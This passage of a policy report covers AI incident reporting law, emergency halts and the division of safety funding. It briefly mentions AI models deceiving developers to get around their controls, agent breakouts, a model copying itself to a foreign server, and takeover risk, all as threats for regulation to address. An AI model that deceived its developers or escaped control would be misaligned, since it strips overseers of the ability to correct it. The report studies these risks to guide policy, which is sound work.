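The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage. They worked less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, where severe harm starts at four. The incident led to escalation only because the fourth criterion let assessors consider the images together. California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision.

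The Grok images and the chatbot users' distress, even taken together, did not reach level four in any category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Both scored three in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining scores, so the decision to escalate depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

The criteria could also exclude a real danger too soon. The alleged ricin plot failed the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in it. That may have been the right decision, but investigators may not know in the first days of an AI-assisted attack whether AI was involved.

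Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers chose cases that had already attracted concern. Testing for false alarms would require applying the same criteria to hundreds of ordinary failures.

Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring continuous harms, such as distress among chatbot users, for changes in their rate. Banks already compare fraud losses with a normal level and issue an alert when they exceed a set tolerance. An AI regulator could similarly investigate if the number of ChatGPT users showing signs of distress each week rose from 500,000 to 600,000 and stayed there for a month.

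The choice of baseline again matters a great deal. If the regulator reset it every year and tolerated rises of less than 20%, the number could grow by 15% annually and double in five years without triggering an alarm. Basing the tolerance on today's rate also means accepting today's level of harm, even if it is already too high. Companies would also have to agree on what to count. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for different problems, so regulators can't yet combine or compare them.

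### What developers have to report

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the reports will be confidential.

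The definition of an incident is much narrower than these deadlines suggest. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
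- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last kind of incident does not require any harm, but it excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Without that exception, developers would have to report successful tests as incidents. But the exception means some of the earliest evidence of deception might not reach the state as an incident report.

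An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That wording would have made more near misses reportable.

Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the known breakouts by AI agents has clearly met the definition in New York's law or the similar ones in California and Illinois. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU's code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it is unclear whether the law required a report.

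The New York rules largely don't cover gradual harm. A chatbot could worsen the mental health of 100,000 people without causing a reportable incident. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the state's new AI office add reporting requirements by regulation, but the office would have to decide whether such harms fit the law's purpose. It would also need staff. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, less than four months before the law was due to take effect.

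Two New York legislators have proposed a stronger version. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) says developers would have to report every three months how much of their AI research they had automated. They would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. These reports could alert officials to a danger before anyone was hurt. The bill would also require examinations by state-licensed experts, which could make it harder for companies to decide for themselves what counts as significant.

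In Congress, a bill introduced in June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would set national standards for incident reporting, catastrophic risk assessment and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It also aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

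### Halts, false alarms and missed ones

To prepare for an emergency halt, a company has to decide in advance who can order one, what evidence they need, which systems must stop, and what would make it safe to restart. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies have set internal triggers but haven't worked out how they would coordinate with each other, cloud providers and governments.

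If a model copies itself to a rented server abroad, its developer can shut down its own machines, but only the server's owner can stop the copy. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would file their plans for such situations, including when they would act and how. If the cloud provider's plan required a court order and the developer's plan assumed a response within an hour, the two companies could discover the conflict before an emergency.

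RAISE Act 2.0 would let New York limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research. The state's attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities. These powers could help if a risk grew over several weeks, but a court would probably be too slow to stop an agent that was already escaping.

The threshold for ordering a shutdown should depend on the harm done by false alarms and by missed emergencies. A shutdown that costs $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion loss in a real emergency is worthwhile if the chance of such an emergency exceeds one in 200. At that threshold, 199 out of 200 shutdowns would be responses to false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm accumulate unnoticed.

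A company can reduce this problem by starting with a response that causes little disruption. Software could pause a single agent and save its records after a weak warning, and managers could halt all training only if the evidence became stronger. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar Chinese framework. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer adds protection and oversight. If the model crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict the model's release or further development.

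With gradual harm, it is often reasonable to wait for better evidence. Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot update is harming 1,000 people a month, but the update also helps a million others. Waiting two months for more data might harm another 2,000 people, which is serious, but it could also keep the regulator from withdrawing the update by mistake. The regulator can't wait for more data if all the damage could happen in an afternoon.

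### Tools that serve both priorities

Some tools are useful for only one priority. Researchers studying loneliness, for example, don't need to measure a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. But reliable records, agreed definitions of harm and outside experts with access to companies' data would help with both priorities.

A staged release may be especially useful. Suppose a company with 700 million weekly users gives a new model to a random seven million of them and leaves the rest with the old one. If 0.07% of users show signs of severe distress in a normal week, that would be about 4,900 of the seven million. If the new model raised this by 10%, there would be about 490 more. Chance would typically change the number by only about 70, so the company could spot the increase within a week.

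During the same week, security staff could look for attempts to misuse the model, and the company could withdraw it if they found a serious problem. The company could also keep the two groups separate for a year to look for slower effects, though this would deny most users a better model if the new one turned out to be safe.

A staged release gives much less protection against a harm that needs only one user. If one of the seven million users started an epidemic with the model's help, withdrawing the model the next day would be too late. A staged release also doesn't work for a model that people can download, because the company can't take back the copies.

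## How to divide the money and people

How much the next dollar can achieve depends on what others already fund. Charities that fund AI safety publish reasonably good figures, laboratories publish very few, and government spending is scattered across many budgets. Hardly any of these figures separate spending on gradual harm from spending on sudden catastrophe.

### What funders and laboratories spend now

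Charitable spending on AI safety is growing quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grantmaking platform, lists 13 funders whose entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough because many entries are guesses and some money appears twice, first when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The table shows five of the funders.

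| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks, including AI safety research and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly grants it recommends to wealthy donors |
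| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not listed | About $10 million | Loss of control, cybersecurity, concentrated power, AI's gradual effects on people |

Some of these funders work on both kinds of harm. The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people is mostly about gradual effects, while its work on model safety could help prevent a sudden catastrophe. By 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of these grants, so outsiders can't tell how it divides the money.

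Sorting grants by subject doesn't separate the money spent on gradual harms from the money spent on sudden ones. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, classified 89 organisations from their websites and put about 86% of the money under AI. A group that studies how AI concentrates political power would fall under AI whether it feared a coup or a slow decline of democracy.

Government spending is harder to add up. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, but companies and foundations supplied some of it. An agency that investigates biased hiring software may record the cost under employment law without mentioning AI. Counting only AI safety grants therefore makes sudden catastrophe look well funded compared with gradual harm, but gradual harm might look better funded if the count also included courts, regulators and companies' own moderators.

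Computing power is laboratories' most valuable resource. Safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautions that this share doesn't directly measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic proposes that laboratories publish figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

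Comparable figures would need common definitions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy to classify everything perfectly. When in doubt, they would count a job as capability research so that companies can't escape a limit by renaming their projects. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their chips and let an independent auditor check the published totals. But even audited totals for "safety" could combine work to protect lonely chatbot users with tests for loss of control.

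People are scarce too, including people who can choose good grants. By Manifund's estimates, the 13 funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff on AI safety, so each full-time staff member will direct an average of about $13 million in 2026.

### Where the next dollar does most good

A funder should compare what one more unit of work would achieve in each area, because the more important area may already have plenty of people working on it. Suppose researchers do 20 units of work on sudden catastrophe and 80 on gradual harm, and a funder can pay for 100 more. A unit might be one researcher's work for a year. In a simple model, the benefit from each area is

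*w* × ln(*k* + *x*)

where *w* is the area's importance, *k* is the existing work and *x* is the new work. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. Going from 20 units to 40 helps as much as going from 80 to 160, if the two areas are equally important.

The next unit adds roughly *w*/(*k* + *x*). At first this is *w*/20 for sudden catastrophe and *w*/80 for gradual harm, so if the two areas are equally important, the first new unit does four times as much good on sudden catastrophe. This advantage shrinks as work on sudden catastrophe increases. The best split makes *w*/(*k* + *x*) the same in both areas, so each area's total work, old and new, is proportional to its importance. If the two are equally important, each should have 100 of the 200 total units, so sudden catastrophe gets 80 of the new units and gradual harm gets 20.

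The table shows the best split for different weights. It also shows how much of the greatest possible gain a funder would get from three simpler policies.

| Importance of sudden catastrophe, compared with gradual harm | Best split of new work, sudden to gradual | Split evenly | All to sudden | All to gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80 to 20 | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Half | 47 to 53 | over 99% | 81% | 73% |
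| One-fifth | 13 to 87 | 88% | 43% | 97% |

The best split depends heavily on the weights. If sudden catastrophe is more than one and a half times as important as gradual harm, it should get all the new money, and if it is less than one-ninth as important, it should get none. The benefit depends much less on the weights. An even split gets at least 88% of the possible gain in all three rows, so two funders who disagree about importance by a factor of five could share a budget without either losing much. This no longer holds for larger disagreements, since an even split would get only 73% of the possible gain if sudden catastrophe were ten times as important.

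The starting figures matter as much as the weights. If there were already 80 units on sudden catastrophe and 20 on gradual harm, treating them as equally important would reverse the answer and give 80 of the new units to gradual harm. We can't tell from the spending figures which starting point is closer to the truth, because that depends on whether we count courts, regulators and company moderators as existing work. Two people who agree about every danger could therefore recommend opposite budgets because they count existing work differently.

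The formula also assumes that returns diminish smoothly. A system for shutting down dangerous AI projects may be almost worthless until it covers every major data centre. For such a project, half the money could buy much less than half the benefit, so a funder should pay for all of it or none. If only 40 of the 80 units for sudden catastrophe could go to competent people this year, the funder might spend some of the rest on training.

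### Whether to act before a warning

A government considering an expensive precaution can also wait for a warning shot. Suppose the danger is real with probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. The precaution costs *C* and averts a share *e* of the loss. If the danger is real, there is a chance *q* that a warning will come in time and people will act on it.

| What happens | Probability | Total cost if the government acts now | Total cost if it waits |
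|---|---|---|---|
| The danger isn't real | 1 − *p* | *C* | 0 |
| The danger is real, and people heed a timely warning | *pq* | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* |
| The danger is real, without such a warning | *p*(1 − *q*) | *C* + (1 − *e*)*L* | *L* |

The costs in the second row are equal, so only the other two rows affect the choice. Acting now wastes *C* if the danger isn't real, but saves *eL* − *C* if the danger is real and no useful warning comes. It is therefore better to act now if

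*p*(1 − *q*)(*eL* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *q*)*eL* > *C*(1 − *pq*)

Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000, and a precaution costs 10 and would halve that loss. Acting now is better than waiting if *q*, the chance of a useful warning, is below about 0.61. The government should therefore act now even if a useful warning is somewhat more likely than not.

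With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even value of *q* depends heavily on *p*.

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now if the chance of a useful warning is below |
|---|---|
| 2% or less | Never worth acting first |
| 3% | 34% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% |

People who put the danger at 2% and people who put it at 20% should therefore disagree about acting now, almost regardless of their views on warning shots. Evidence about warnings matters most to people whose estimates fall in between. The incidents of 2026 suggest that people can recognise a warning quickly and still respond to it slowly, but they don't provide a value for *q*.

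The model leaves out false alarms. If a harmless situation had a 30% chance of producing a false alarm that made the government act, waiting would save less money, and the break-even *q* would rise from 0.61 to 0.73. False alarms could also make people ignore a true warning, which would lower *q* and strengthen the case for acting first.

The calculation also assumes that the precaution works equally well after a warning. If the shorter time meant that it averted only a quarter of the loss instead of half, the government should act now even if a warning were certain. But a warning might also show which precaution to take, and if late action then averted 80% of the loss, the break-even *q* would fall to 0.38. This favours starting early on measures that take years, such as training inspectors, and waiting on measures whose design depends on how the failure happens.

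Instead of paying for the full precaution, the government can spend less to make a warning more useful, for example by hiring investigators and drafting laws in advance. In the original example, raising *q* by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × 5% × 490, or about 2.5, to a government that waits. Preparation that achieves this could therefore be worth funding if it costs less than a quarter as much as the precaution.

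The cost *C* should include any harm the precaution itself does. A licensing system that entrenched a monopoly, for example, might cost far more than its staff and paperwork. If *C* were 25 instead of 10, acting first would not be worthwhile at any *q*.

### Risks that may come early

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that people who work on existential risk should give extra weight to dangers that might come soon. A danger that arrives in 50 years will attract decades of work from people who haven't started their careers yet, but only people working now can prevent one that arrives in five. If returns diminish, an extra researcher achieves more on the earlier danger, because fewer people will ever work on it.

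Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for AI that arrives by 2035 with work for AI that arrives between 2035 and 2085. He says that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. The same reasoning is also the main justification for the logarithm in the budget model above.

The relative value of work on early AI is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them.

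| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI comes soon, compared with later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to early AI, compared with later AI | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work that later AI will receive, compared with early AI | 10 | 1.4–30 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable even though early AI seemed much less likely.

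In a second model, current work attracts more people to the field, which keeps growing exponentially. That favours work on later AI, because the growth has more time to take effect. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, for which the median ratio was 3. Multiplying by 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies between the two models and only weakly favours more work on early AI.

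The estimates came from at most eight people at one institute, and they varied enough to reverse the result. They are also out of date. If the first ratio were now 1 and the others hadn't changed, the two models would give 15 and 3, both favouring early AI. But the other ratios have probably changed too, since far more people now work on AI that may arrive soon.

Early risks can be gradual, and gradual harms that already exist are the earliest of all. Cotton-Barratt's argument applies only partly to these existing harms, because researchers can still repair a biased lending system in 2035. The argument is strongest for risks with a deadline after which work no longer helps, such as a catastrophe that would happen in 2028. A gradual loss of human influence could also have such a deadline, if people will soon lose the bargaining power they need to reverse it.

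### How much a government could justify spending

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who forecast rare model failures) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if the lives of future generations are given no weight.

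US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than annual GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

In Jones's model, a typical American aged about 40 chooses between spending on ordinary consumption and spending to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. The baseline assumptions are:

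- the risk is 1%, and comes at the end of ten years
- spending could eliminate half of it at most
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part
- the person's remaining life is worth 180 times a year's consumption today

After ten years the person has fewer years left, so with some discounting their life is worth about 120 times a year's consumption. For small amounts of spending, the best share of GDP is roughly

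(removable risk × value of life) − 1/(effectiveness × years)

With the baseline numbers, this is 0.5% × 120 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP a year. The approximation doesn't hold at spending this high, because each extra dollar removes less risk and giving up more consumption hurts more. The exact answer is 15.8%. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk.

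Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing most of the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges.

| Case | Average best spending, share of GDP | Best spending is at least 1% | Best spending is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count, risk 0–2% | 8.1% | 65.1% of simulations | 33.1% |
| A future generation also counts | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Only people alive today count, risk 0–10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

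In the main case, "most" means about two-thirds. Jones chose the ranges, so this figure isn't the probability that the conclusion is right. With everything else at its baseline, the best amount to spend is nothing if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the risk stays at 1% but spending can remove only a tenth of it.

The least certain input is how much risk reduction money can buy. Nobody has evidence that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or even a hundredth of it. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion, more than 150 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. The existing field couldn't spend that much well, at least not for many years. So the model is a better argument for increasing spending quickly than for jumping to any particular percentage.

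*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by the economist Danial Lashkari, raises several other problems. During COVID-19, people could see who was dying and what shutting a business would cost, but it is less clear what the investment in reducing AI risk would be. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable, and the US spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on limiting it. Most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so a government can't easily treat safety spending as a separate choice. Lashkari also asks about catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or extreme concentration of power. A model built on the value of avoiding death gives these gradual harms no weight.

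Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of cost-benefit analysis to three dangers together. They start from Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, more than half of humanity. The average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

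More than half of this figure comes from Ord's judgement about AI. It also depends on the assumption that every decade is equally dangerous, which Shulman and Thornley acknowledge may be wrong. But the argument holds without an accurate figure, since many precautions would be worth their cost even if the risk were much lower. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one committed to longtermism. Voters who also care about the distant future could pay for extras, such as refuges to help civilization recover.

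Cost-benefit analysis lets a government compare gradual and sudden harms in the same units. At $10 million per life, a $100 million programme to make medical software safer is worthwhile if it prevents ten deaths. Spending the same money on preventing a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by about three in 100 million. Nobody could measure such a small change, so the government would also need experts to judge whether each catastrophe project could plausibly work.

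### How productive safety research would have to be

The effectiveness of safety research is also the main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which models how an AI laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system.

Gan describes danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

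1 − e^(−*H*)

The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that going at full speed from automating software engineering to building AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk, which corresponds to *H* = 1.39. If safety knowledge halved the hazard throughout, the risk would be 50%. Halving the hazard again would lower the risk to 29%.

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard below a ceiling of about 1% a month and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the hazard nearly six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy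 could keep both promises.

One way to keep them is to do only safety research at first and then repeat the full-speed path. Because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half. It can use the rest to serve customers and do more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

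A pause in AI development is much less useful without safety research. Existing models can still cause a catastrophe during the pause, so the extra months add risk unless researchers use them to build protection.

A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines who should give up computing power for safety. In its results, taking computing power from customers and doing more of the safety work early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best policy tested that also slows capability research. A laboratory could therefore substantially reduce the risk without delaying its next model, provided the paper's assumptions about safety research are right.

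The numbers are judgements, not measurements, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of losing control. The models also depend on today's methods continuing to work on stronger AI, which someone worried about a treacherous turn would doubt. In the scenario, safety starts with 5% of all computing power, or about 9% of the computing power used for research. Anthropic's 6% is lower than that 9%, though its categories may differ.

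Larsen and Dean would instead limit capability research directly. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

### Choosing under deep uncertainty

A funder may be unsure how much weight to give sudden catastrophe. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that sudden catastrophe is one-fifth as important as gradual harm and a 10% chance that it is ten times as important. The usual approach is to average the weights by probability, which gives 1.18. In the budget model, sudden catastrophe would then get 88 of the 100 new units, although the funder is 90% sure that it should get 13.

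The funder could instead divide the budget between the two views in proportion to how likely each is to be right. It would allocate ten units according to the less likely view, all to sudden catastrophe, and 90 according to the other, with about 12 going to sudden catastrophe, for a total of 22. Averaging maximises the expected benefit, but lets an extreme view dominate if the stakes it claims are large enough. Dividing the budget prevents this, but could underfund a danger that really is enormous. The difference between 88 and 22 comes entirely from the decision rule, so better forecasts of AI wouldn't settle which to choose unless they changed the funder's views.

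Lashkari mentions a third approach, ambiguity aversion, in which people choose the policy that does best under the least favourable probabilities they consider plausible. This approach usually supports more precaution, but it does little to help divide a budget if the worst plausible gradual harm is also catastrophic.

Work that helps with both kinds of harm avoids some of this difficulty. When resources are split in the best way, a little more specialised work would do the same amount of good in either area. A shared project is therefore better than a specialised one if it does more than half as much good in each area as specialised work there. For example, a team that investigates AI incidents might do 60% as much good as specialists on chatbot harm and 60% as much as specialists on escaped agents. Adding resources to that team would then achieve 20% more than adding the same resources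 to either group of specialists.

If the team were only 40% as useful as specialists in each area, specialists would be better. Almost any applicant can claim that a project helps with everything, so funders should check whether this is true. They can reasonably test it by asking what the project would do differently if only one of the dangers were real. If it would change a great deal, it may be two projects that need separate staff.

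### Reserves that can be moved

A funder that expects better evidence soon can hold some money back. In the original 100-unit example, sudden catastrophe might be as important as gradual harm or one-fifth as important, with even odds, and the funder will find out which next year. The best final split will be 80 units for sudden catastrophe and 20 for gradual harm in the first case, and 13 and 87 in the second. Sudden catastrophe should therefore get at least 13 units and gradual harm at least 20 in either case, so the funder can commit those 33 units now and keep the other 67 until it finds out.

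Holding this reserve increases the expected benefit by about 8% compared with spending everything now, if waiting doesn't reduce what the reserve can achieve. It usually does, because researchers take other jobs and problems become harder to fix. If delay would waste more than about a sixth of the reserve, spending everything immediately would be better than holding back so much. Holding a large reserve for evidence that may never arrive would also be a mistake.

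Some funders can already make grants quickly. About 40 people can approve the SFF's "Speculation Grants", with a combined budget of around $20 million. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average, while Coefficient Giving may take up to three months to decide on some applications. But quick grants would achieve little after an accident if nobody qualified were free to investigate it. So a reserve also needs people, such as security engineers whose employers have agreed to release them in an emergency.

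A funder's emergency reserve would be safer in cash or government bonds than in AI company shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, points out that many safety funders' wealth probably depends on AI companies, and asks what would happen if those companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted relayed an AI model's estimate that the chance of this was 10%, and thought it might be higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after a crash, since AI progress would probably slow down. That may be true of an ordinary crash, but a serious AI accident could also make the shares collapse, just when the money was needed to respond to it.
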